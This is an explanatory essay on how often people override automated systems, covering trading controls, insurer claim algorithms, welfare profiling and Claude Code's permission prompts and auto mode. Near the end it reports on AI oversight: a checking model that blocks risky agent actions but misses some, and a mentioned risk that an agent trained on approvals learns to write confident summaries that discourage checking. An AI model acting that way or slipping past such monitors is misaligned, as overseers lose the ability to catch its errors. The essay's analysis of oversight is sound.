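At 8:56, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings. Some were for *hard blocks*, limits that a trader cannot override, and the rest were for *soft blocks*, which can be overridden. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a parallel decision by the UK's banking supervisor, reports 65 hard blocks, which leaves 646 soft ones. Only the first 18 warnings were visible without scrolling. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without reading the whole list.

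A second window showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders began reaching the trading system at 8:56:40, so the trader had dealt with both windows in 40 seconds or less. Reading the 711 warnings at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes.

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created it | 349 | $444 billion |
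| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Two teams were supposed to monitor trading for problems. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds but did not escalate them. When European share prices fell, the desk called other traders and checked news services to find out why, without realising that its own firm was selling. The other team's software had filtered out most of the alerts about suspended orders. This team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

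The trader found the mistake first, after opening a risk report at 9:07 and seeing a large and growing bet against European shares. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

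The same person overrode the automation twice that morning, first letting the orders through by mistake and then correctly stopping them. The second override was an unusual correction, because the algorithm was following its instructions exactly and the instructions were wrong.

These overrides are no easier to count than a bank's. The first could count as one click or as 646 overruled warnings. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, but a manager who looked only at whether the trader had stopped the algorithm would have seen a single successful intervention.

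The trader had time to correct the mistake mainly because the algorithm traded slowly. The VWAP algorithm was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Knight's router, by contrast, sent its orders as fast as it could. If Citigroup's algorithm had put the whole basket up for sale at once, the trader would have had almost nothing left to cancel.

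### Choosing the right limit

Citigroup's hard blocks worked as designed but still let $196 billion through because they applied to each stock separately. The software blocked any single stock order worth more than $2 billion, so a basket of 349 stocks could reach $698 billion without exceeding the value limit. Three days after the accident, Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million, which would still allow a basket of the same number of stocks to reach about $87 billion.

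A limit on the value of the whole basket solves this problem. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London order was 111 times as large, so the New York limit would have cancelled all of it. London did have a soft limit of $100 million per basket, but with the data feed down, the warning showed only that the software could not find the basket's value, and it appeared at the bottom of the list.

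Hard blocks also have a drawback, because they stop some orders that a firm means to send. A soft block lets an experienced trader send an unusual but correct order without delay. Firms can combine the two, with a soft limit near the top of the normal range and a hard limit at a size that no trader would intend. The hard limit then contains the damage if the trader wrongly overrides the soft one. London had no hard limit to cap the value of a basket once the trader had clicked through the warnings.

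People can also weaken a limit after setting it. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. That was reasonable in those conditions, but nobody reviewed it afterwards. Two years later, the control suspended only 8 of the mistaken orders, and the FCA concluded it would have suspended more at 5%.

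According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, equity derivatives traders also changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 changes were increases, so most may have been harmless, but a risk team has little control over traders who can change a limit about 70 times a month without approval.

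Sometimes a limit is disabled by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off some checks that duplicated others, and a software bug disabled several more, including one that looked for duplicate orders. That May, an algorithm began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The stock exchange noticed the problem at 2:27 p.m., before Citigroup's own monitors did, because the disabled control could not raise an alert. An IT team got approval from a trading desk and cancelled the parent order by 2:45, after the algorithm had generated 1,066,493 child orders from it. At 600 a second, it would have sent about 650,000 of them after the exchange noticed.

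### Whether firms test these controls

RTS 6 requires firms to assess their trading systems every year. Firms must check that the kill switch and other controls can withstand twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. They must also test their arrangements for dealing with disruptions, which include a policy for using the kill switch and a way of shutting an algorithm down without disturbing the market.

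The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how well ten firms that trade with their own money followed the rule. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many, an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's servers. Firms also started new algorithms on small trades that they watched closely.

The FCA found weaker arrangements for the people responsible for the controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who owned each control. Some lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, and some compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge the traders. In a crisis, these gaps could leave an employee unsure whether they were allowed to stop an algorithm or when they should.

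Testing also varied between firms. Some ran algorithms through simulations of past market crises and updated the simulations after each new crisis, while others used a narrow range of scenarios or had no written testing procedures. The FCA drew on firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It published no results on kill switches, such as how many firms had tested one or how long the test took. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, shows that the regulator asked two of the firms for formal attestations to make sure they made progress.

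EU supervisors jointly reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, prompted by a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022 that coincided with a mistaken order by Citigroup. ESMA reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but that practices differed and were "not always robust". Its non-binding 2026 briefing advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change its limits, its alert triggers or the logic of its kill switch. Under the briefing, a firm that uses someone else's algorithm should also be able to suspend it without the supplier's permission.

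In 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors warned that problems in its electronic trading could prevent the firm from effectively monitoring when someone used a kill switch and when trading resumed. In 2021, they found that the firm's testing teams could not show that they had adequately carried out annual tests of trading controls. An independent reviewer appointed after the 2022 accident found that the firm had tested its systems individually but had not tested how an order moved from one to the next, as the mistaken basket had done on its way to the market.

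### How often traders intervene

There is little public data on how often traders stop or change algorithms. The FCA's 2025 review does not give the number of manual cancellations, kill-switch uses or overridden warnings at the ten firms. The enforcement cases describe days when something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often traders step in on ordinary days or how often they are right to do so.

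In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in the firm's European share-trading business was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. They warned that mistaken orders might reach the market as a result. The trader clicked through the 711 warnings 21 months later.

Another accident suggests that overriding warnings was routine. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning about price limits and sent the order anyway. The warning reflected a real fault, because a software update had wrongly applied clients' price limits to the firm's own trades. The trader noticed the problem only because the order was taking so long, and said that traders often saw the same pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's loss was minor, but the case shows why the missing figures matter. Managers could have used a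 record of how often traders overrode the pop-up, and how often it had been right, to judge whether the warning was still useful.

A useful intervention rate would need a separate denominator for each kind of intervention. For soft blocks, this could be the number of orders that triggered a warning, and for cancellations, the number of parent orders.

### Overruling an investment model

An investment model that adjusts a portfolio once a week leaves a portfolio manager much more time to look up the companies, read the proposed trades and strike some out. RTS 6 exempts such a model from the testing requirements if people place all of its orders by hand. ESMA likewise does not count software as algorithmic trading if it only points out an opportunity and no algorithm then carries out the trade.

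A fund can judge these overrides better than a bank can judge its refusals, because a share has a price whether or not the fund bought it. The fund can record the portfolio the model recommended and compare it with the one it held. If the fund is large, the comparison may overstate the model's returns, because buying the shares the model recommended would have pushed up their prices.

It takes many overrides to show whether a manager has any skill. Suppose that the monthly returns of individual shares typically differ from the market's by 10 percentage points in either direction, and that a manager blocks 20 of the model's purchases a year. If the results are independent, luck alone will typically move the average return of the 20 blocked shares by 10 ÷ √20, or about 2.2 points. Avoiding shares that do 1 point worse than average is a valuable skill, but it would take about 400 overrides,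 or 20 years, for that 1 point to be twice the typical effect of luck.

A fund might forbid managers to overrule the model's individual positions because it could not find out in time whether they did this well. The managers would still have authority over the model's design, the data it uses and the amount of money it may risk. An override rate of zero would then reflect the fund's decision about where human judgment is most useful.

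Such a rule is hardest to follow in a market crisis. The manager may know something the model's data doesn't include, such as that other funds are being forced to sell the same shares. One response is to halve every position, which reduces risk without changing the model's ranking of the shares. A fund with 500 positions would then log 500 overrides, but all of them would rest on one judgment about the market. If the decision saved money, the fund would have evidence of only one good override.

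## What makes people stop overriding

The table below compares loan officers, pilots and traders, including who pays when they get an override wrong.

| | Loan officers | Pilots | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the authority | The officer, within the lender's rules | The captain | The trader, though some overrides need the risk team's approval |
| Intervention window | Days or weeks | Seconds to minutes | Under a second for a fast order, up to a day for a slow one, weeks at some funds |
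| What counts as an override | Refusing an applicant above the cutoff or approving one below it | Taking over from the autopilot or correcting it because of what it is doing | Stopping or changing an algorithm, clicking through a warning, or rejecting a model's trades |
| Known rate | No general figure. At one Chinese lender, the AI had advised against 60.9% of the loans officers approved | No figure for takeovers. Crews abandon 3 to 5% of unstable approaches | No figure for ordinary days. One Citigroup trader overrode all 646 soft warnings on one order |
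| Who pays for a wrong override | The lender for a bad loan, the applicant for a wrong refusal | Everyone on board, and the airline | The firm, and other investors if prices move |
| Who pays for a missed override | The same people | The same people | The same people |

The rates in the table are not comparable. The Chinese lender's 60.9% is a share of approved loans, so it leaves out applicants the officers turned away. The pilots' figure is a share of unstable approaches, which make up about 4% of all approaches, and the crew may be flying by hand during them. The trader made all 646 overrides with a single click one morning.

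People who can override a system differ in how much they lose when they miss its errors. A pilot who misses an autopilot's error can die in the crash, and a trader who misses an algorithm's error can cost the firm millions within minutes. A loan officer who lets a wrong refusal stand usually loses nothing and never finds out. Two US health insurers and Poland's job centres provide more detailed evidence of why people rarely override. Their reviewers were in much the same position as the loan officer, because missed errors mostly harmed patients and job seekers.

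### Too little time for each case

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, checks some claims with a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company keeps a list of the illnesses that each test or treatment must be for if it is to pay. If a claim does not match the list, the software flags it and a company doctor signs the denial. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctor has formal authority over each of these decisions.

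In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At five minutes each, those claims would have taken about five years of full-time work.

A doctor cannot open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and without the file has little basis for disagreeing with the software. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. More time would have made little difference unless the doctors had used it to read the records.

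One patient's doctor ordered a $350 blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, although such a record would normally require a test. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, so about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would not be reconsidered. ProPublica later reported figures from a congressional committee on Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the US public insurance program for older and disabled people. Patients appealed about a fifth of refusals to authorise care in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Those refusals came from a different process, and patients with strong cases are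 probably more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't show that 80% of PXDX denials were wrong.

The savings depended on short reviews. Former executives said a conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce about 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing those claims conventionally would probably have cost more than denying them saved. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

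Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, the company also disputed the 1.2-second figure. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Checking only whether a code matches a policy can reasonably be quick, but a doctor who does only that will not notice when the policy is wrong for a particular patient.

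Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The judge dismissed their main claim, for unpaid benefits, and half of the original plaintiffs, but let others pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. When they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, the two sides were still gathering evidence and asked for more time. The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027 and had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. The public evidence also doesn't show Cigna's override rate, which is how often doctors approved a claim that the software had flagged.

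### Targets that penalise disagreement

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, manages the care of patients who move from hospital to a nursing home. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long each patient will need to stay by comparing them with 6 million earlier patients. A case manager gathers the records and recommends whether to keep paying, and a company doctor makes the final decision.

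In 2023, Ross and Herman of the health news site STAT reported that NaviHealth had told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of its algorithm's predictions in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to each manager's patients as a group. Under the 1% target, if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay no more than 101. If one of them needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early.

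Even a case manager with perfect judgment could easily miss such a target. Suppose stays average 17 days and typically vary by 8 days in either direction, and a manager handles 400 patients a year. Luck alone would typically move the manager's yearly average by about 0.4 days, or 2.4%. Even if the algorithm's predictions were right on average, the manager would exceed the 1% limit in about one year in three.

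Former employees said that staff who missed the length-of-stay target risked discipline or dismissal. Managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said NaviHealth fired her partly for missing the target, although she had also missed paperwork deadlines. Staff who expect this treatment have a reason not to request an extension, even when the patient needs one, and if they don't request it, the doctor never hears of the disagreement.

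In 2021, some case managers complained that patients they considered unready to leave were losing coverage, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The case managers had the information but the doctor had the formal authority, so neither had much real authority over the decision. The case managers' information could also be limited. One, who had 27 patients at a time and 40 in a busy week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

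Some refusals to extend a patient's stay may have been justified. Several former employees found the algorithm helpful, and one supported its aim of getting patients home sooner, since the risk of infection is lower there. Ross and Herman relied on internal documents and a small number of former employees, and did not report what share of patients stayed beyond the predicted date. Their evidence shows that disagreeing with the algorithm could harm a case manager's career, but not how often this kept case managers from correcting its errors.

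UnitedHealth said it was "false" that NaviHealth used the tool to deny care or encouraged staff to do so. It said medical directors made these decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it judged employees on many factors. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and did not apply to the care of individual patients. When patients' families sued in 2023, UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the case "has no merit".

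The judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce records since November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who made recommendations about this care. UnitedHealth also had to produce documents on whether it had designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. The court postponed the question of whether nH Predict decided coverage. According to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense.

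### Blame for the person who disagrees

A reviewer may hesitate to override even without a target, because an override puts the reviewer's judgment on record. If the override is wrong, the reviewer has to explain it, whereas a reviewer who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the machine.

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which affected what help they could get. Roughly a third fell into the third profile, which excluded them from most programs. The software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest after an interview.

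Counsellors could change the profiling result, but they had to type a justification, and an on-screen warning reminded them that the system recorded every change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of all profilings, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. These figures are compatible because job centres had an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Profiling each person once would produce about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or just under three for each counsellor who had ever made one.

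The researchers attribute the low rate partly to the time the justification took and to the possibility that the ministry would inspect it. They do not report that the ministry punished anyone, so the evidence is stronger for fear of scrutiny than for actual blame. Counsellors did not have to justify agreeing with the software. Unemployed people could not appeal their profile, and some did not know they had one, so a counsellor who left a wrong profile in place was unlikely to face a complaint.

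This imbalance can discourage even well-founded overrides. Suppose a wrong override would cause a counsellor ten times as much trouble as wrongly following the software. A counsellor who wanted to avoid trouble would override only when at least 91% sure that the software was wrong. If both mistakes harmed the unemployed person equally, the right threshold would be 50%, so the counsellor would leave the profile unchanged between 50% and 91%, even though changing it would probably help.

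Time pressure also contributed. Interviews took an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, so even a two-minute justification would have made an interview much longer. The software demanded this extra work and recorded the counsellor's decision in the same step, so it is impossible to tell from the 0.58% which mattered more.

Counsellors could also influence the result without overriding it. The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, for example, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" as the reason a homeless person could not find work. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes counsellors who were critical of the algorithm but worked around it without openly correcting it. The 0.58% override rate therefore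 understates how much counsellors affected the results, just as a bank's override rate understates loan officers' influence when they alter the inputs to a credit score. These workarounds did not always help the unemployed person, since the third profile offered the least support.

In 2016, an administrative court ruled that the ministry had to disclose the algorithm. Job centres stopped using the system in 2019, according to GISWatch, an annual review of technology and human rights.

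### Attention falls when errors are rare

Some reviewers have enough time and nothing to fear, but still stop noticing errors. A person who reads hundreds of correct outputs in a row starts to expect the next one to be correct and reads it less closely. This differs from the rational inattention in Aghion and Tirole's model, because it can happen to someone who is trying to concentrate.

Missed errors can make the machine seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. An error will come up about every ten working days. A reviewer who catches only half of them will notice about one a month and may conclude that the machine is wrong once in 2,000 outputs. The reviewer then has a reason to check even less carefully, unless someone later points out the missed errors.

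Mitchell and colleagues review evidence of a similar shift among software developers who supervise AI coding agents. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault. The review also includes developers' own accounts of losing focus, which show that the problem exists but not how many errors they miss as a result. Testers can measure that by planting errors and checking whether developers catch fewer of them as a session goes on.

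Too many warnings can reduce people's attention, just as too few errors can. When most warnings are false, people learn to click through them, so they override a larger share of warnings while paying less attention. Citigroup's traders may have done this with their price-limit pop-up. By contrast, a reviewer who approves outputs overrides less often as their attention falls.

### Skills fade or never form

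In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to take over. The machine handles the routine cases people would normally practise on and leaves them the rare, difficult ones.

Experienced workers may lose skills they no longer use, which is why regulators want airline pilots to fly by hand more often. Newcomers may never learn those skills in the first place. For example, a junior loan officer who has only seen applications with a score attached may not know how to assess one without a score.

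Losing skill can lower or raise the override rate. An officer who lacks confidence may accept every score, while one who doesn't realise how much skill they have lost may override often and badly. In both cases, skill loss reduces the number of overrides that correct a wrong score.

The Chinese lender's records offer some indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers with no experience of the borrower's industry made smaller improvements to the AI's loan terms, or made them worse. This shows that experience helps, but not that working with the AI had eroded it, since the officers were new to the company.

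Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. This is weak evidence about reviewers, because essay writers are not overseeing a machine. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that such effects are modest and that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and the person has to keep up. That is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be harder than using a search engine, but only repeated tests of the same reviewers could show whether their skills were declining.

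### When the machine is better than its reviewer

People may also override less because the machine has become better than they are. Chen and colleagues cite two studies in which machines outperformed people at lending. Liu (2022) found that a machine-learning model beat the loan officers at a small-business lender, partly because the officers used less information and gave too much weight to the most striking parts of it. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that a machine beat human underwriters of car loans, who struggled with complex cases and had an incentive to underprice loans to win business.

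Giving reviewers more time and protecting them from blame would help show why they rarely override the machine. If time pressure or fear was holding them back, they should correct more of its mistakes. If the machine simply makes better decisions than they do, the changes should produce few extra overrides, or ones that make decisions worse. At NaviHealth and in the Polish job centres, some staff disagreed with the software but did not or could not override it, which suggests that the low override rate did not simply reflect agreement. But these staff may have sincerely disagreed with software that made better decisions than they would have.

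A machine can improve while its reviewers get worse, and both changes lower the override rate. A machine that is better on average may still make errors that a person could easily catch.

### How a low rate can lead to staff cuts

An override usually takes more staff time than an approval, and reviewing the many decisions that need no correction also takes time. A company that sees few overrides may conclude that it is paying too many reviewers. If it cuts staff, the remaining reviewers have less time for each case, find fewer errors and override even less.

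Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers catch every error if they have ten minutes per case, and proportionally fewer if they have less. They never overturn a correct decision. The company starts with 100 hours of review a day, and each year it resets that daily budget to five hours for every override reviewers made per day the year before.

| Year | Review hours per day | Minutes per case | Overrides per day | Override rate per decision | Errors let through per day |
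|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 1.2% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.7% | 12.8 |
| 3 | 36 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 0.4% | 15.7 |
| 4 | 22 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.3% | 17.4 |

The machine is no better in year 4 than in year 1, but a manager who looked only at the override rate might think its errors had fallen by more than three quarters. The shorter reviews would also give reviewers less practice, and managers might set speed targets to cope with the backlog.

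The outcome depends on what an override is worth to the company. Suppose each error does harm equal in value to 20 hours of review, and customers bear three quarters of it. The company bears only five hours' worth, and reviewers in this example need about 8.3 hours to find each error, so it will keep cutting review time. If it counted all of the harm, it would budget 20 hours per override, and the same rule would increase review time until reviewers caught every error. A health insurer may have even less reason to fund review, because correcting a wrongful denial means paying the claim as well as the reviewer.

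Parts of this loop appear in the evidence, but no case shows all of it. At Cigna, Muney linked short reviews to the cost of hiring doctors, but the company designed the reviews to be short from the start. ProPublica did not report that Cigna cut staff because its doctors rarely disagreed. In Poland, the government gave job centres a new task without fixing their existing staff shortages. NaviHealth's number of clinical employees grew significantly after UnitedHealth bought it in 2020, the opposite of what the loop predicts. NaviHealth later tightened its target from 3% to 1%, but Ross and Herman do not attribute this to staff rarely departing from the algorithm. The step from a low override rate to staff cuts is therefore an inference from the company's incentives.

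Mitchell and colleagues describe a different loop, which they call "potential", in how an AI agent is trained. If a developer trains the agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage closer checking. This could happen even if the number of reviewers never changed.

### When overriding comes back

The Chinese lender that had left every decision to its AI brought loan officers back when the AI's rejections began to slow its growth. The lost business gave it a strong reason to restore human judgment. It might never have noticed the problem if only the rejected applicants had suffered.

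The half-hour meeting with each applicant also gave the officers what they needed to disagree with the AI. Chen and colleagues found that soft information improved results more on loans the AI had advised against than on loans it had recommended. Complexity and fatigue also worsened results more on the loans it had advised against, probably because overruling a recommendation takes more effort than following it. A lender that brings officers back but gives them only a minute per case could therefore end up with more overrides and worse loans.

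An insurer has less reason to make such a change when its software wrongly denies claims, because the insurer keeps the money. Patients can apply some pressure by appealing, and regulators can change the rules. Medicare's administrators told insurers that, from 2024, they could not end payment for nursing home care based on an algorithm's prediction alone.

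## What buyers and the law ask for, and what users do afterwards

Companies that buy AI systems often insist on a human reviewer even where no regulator requires one. Gurtu (2026) argues in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie* that corporate buyers have learned to look for the phrase "human in the loop" before approving a product, but that most products sold under that label give nobody a practical way to interrupt an action in progress. This is an insider's impression, since Gurtu runs an AI company and gives no figures. There is better evidence on how much people want the option to step in and what they do once they have it.

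### An option that people like and use badly

Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested the appeal of this option in an online experiment (described in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs) with 292 students at the Swiss university ETH. The students read short personal profiles and predicted how well each person had done in a math test. For help, they could choose an estimate from another person or from a statistical model that Dietvorst and colleagues had built for a 2018 study. The researchers picked human estimates that were almost identical to the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

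Students who had to accept whatever estimate they chose picked the algorithm's 66% of the time. Among students who could adjust the estimate before submitting it, that share was 7 percentage points higher, and they felt more confident in their predictions.

The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They changed the algorithm's estimates less than the human ones, although the numbers were nearly the same. Whether an estimate came from the algorithm or a human, they were less likely to adjust it when it was badly wrong than when it was slightly wrong. When they did correct a large error, they tended to make a smaller change.

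This is the opposite of what an overseer should do, but the students may not have been careless, since they could not see which estimates were bad. The large errors probably occurred when someone's result was unusual for their profile, and a student reading the same profile would have made the same mistake. The loan officers who improved on the Chinese lender's AI had spoken to the applicants and had information the AI lacked.

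A company might still gain from offering the option to adjust if it leads more people to use a better tool. Suppose an algorithm is off by 15 percentiles on average and the human alternative by 20. Raising the algorithm's share of decisions from 66% to 73% would cut the average error by 0.35 percentiles. If people's adjustments added more error than that, the option would do net harm. In the experiment, the algorithm and the human alternative were equally accurate, so switching to the algorithm did not offset the error that the adjustments added.

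### From asking every time to asking rarely

Anthropic's AI program Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Under its original settings, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it required the user's approval before every command and file change, and each approval prompt was what Baum and Laux call a gate.

Users accepted 93% of these prompts in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The override rate per prompt therefore fell from 7% to 3%. Claude Code may have been proposing better commands by then, or users may have been reading them less carefully.

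Anthropic thinks that many users were clicking by reflex. Most of the 1,053 paid testers in its experiment approved a planted dangerous command, which supports this view. Users' responses to plans, the task outlines that Claude Code sometimes submits before starting work, also support it. Users rejected 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for prompts. They can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many plans were wrong. But people seem far more willing to object to an outline of the whole job than to one more command in a long series.

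Many users had already turned the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users the rule covered any command, and for another 43% it was broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

These settings also change what the 97% means, because its denominator includes only the prompts that users saw. Suppose Claude Code runs 200 commands in a day, a developer's rules approve 150 of them automatically, and the developer rejects 3% of the other 50. The developer has overridden 3% of prompts but only 0.75% of commands. If the rules cover the routine commands, the remaining prompts should be for more doubtful ones, and a developer who read them closely would probably reject a larger share.

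On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A second AI model now checks actions that could do damage. It blocks those that look irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's environment, and Claude Code then usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return. This limit works much like the throttle that EU rules require for trading algorithms.

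A log of human overrides would not include commands blocked by the second model, just as it would not include traders' orders stopped by a hard limit, because no person overrode anything. At the software company Gusto, about one session in ten since mid-May has included a block by the second model.

### Who lost a safeguard and who gained one

Auto mode adds a check for developers who had switched off every prompt, but removes one for developers who read each command. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. In tests of that early version, the checking model let through about nine of 52 risky actions (17%) that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

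The new default applied automatically to people who had never chosen a setting. Those who had chosen one, including a setting that skips all checks, were asked at most once whether they wanted to switch. The change presumably moved some people who had been clicking through prompts without reading them, but it also moved any careful reviewers who had kept the original settings.

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the result could reverse if the software flagged the two kinds at different rates. If it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include about 6 harmful manual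 sessions and 7 harmful auto-mode sessions. Users may also choose manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in all these figures. It collected most of the data, decided what to publish, and sells a product that is worth more when it can run for hours without anyone watching. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The 17% miss rate is more credible because it was awkward for Anthropic to publish. The approval rates are harder for outsiders to assess because Anthropic has not released the prompts behind them.

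On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In August, it had planned to switch Enterprise customers within about a month, but in October it said their switch was still to come and promised to email their administrators beforehand. Administrators can already turn auto mode on or off for their whole organisation. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

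### Supervision can move

A user who stops approving each command may still be supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

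Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the work run and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users have replaced a gate with a switch. A company that counted only rejected prompts would conclude that its most experienced developers had stopped supervising, even though they interrupted nearly twice as often as beginners.

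Users often interrupt for reasons other than an error. In 32% of interruptions, they stopped Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to inform or correct Claude Code in about 3% of work steps. The study also compares different groups of people, so the experienced users may always have been more inclined to interrupt than those who gave up on the product early.

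An interruption can also come too late. Rejecting a command that would delete a folder saves the folder, but interrupting afterwards may not. Among uninterrupted work steps, the length that only one in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the typical step lasted only about 45 seconds.

On complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, most often to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses help when it detects its own uncertainty, but they don't protect against mistakes it makes with confidence. In tools that developers built on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where errors were probably harder to spot.

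Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require manual approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Such a rule would also make Anthropic's own product slower and less attractive. Even so, the approval rates suggest that users would click through many approvals with little review.

### When a score counts as a decision

European law has long treated decisions made by machines alone differently from decisions involving a person. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand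 human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

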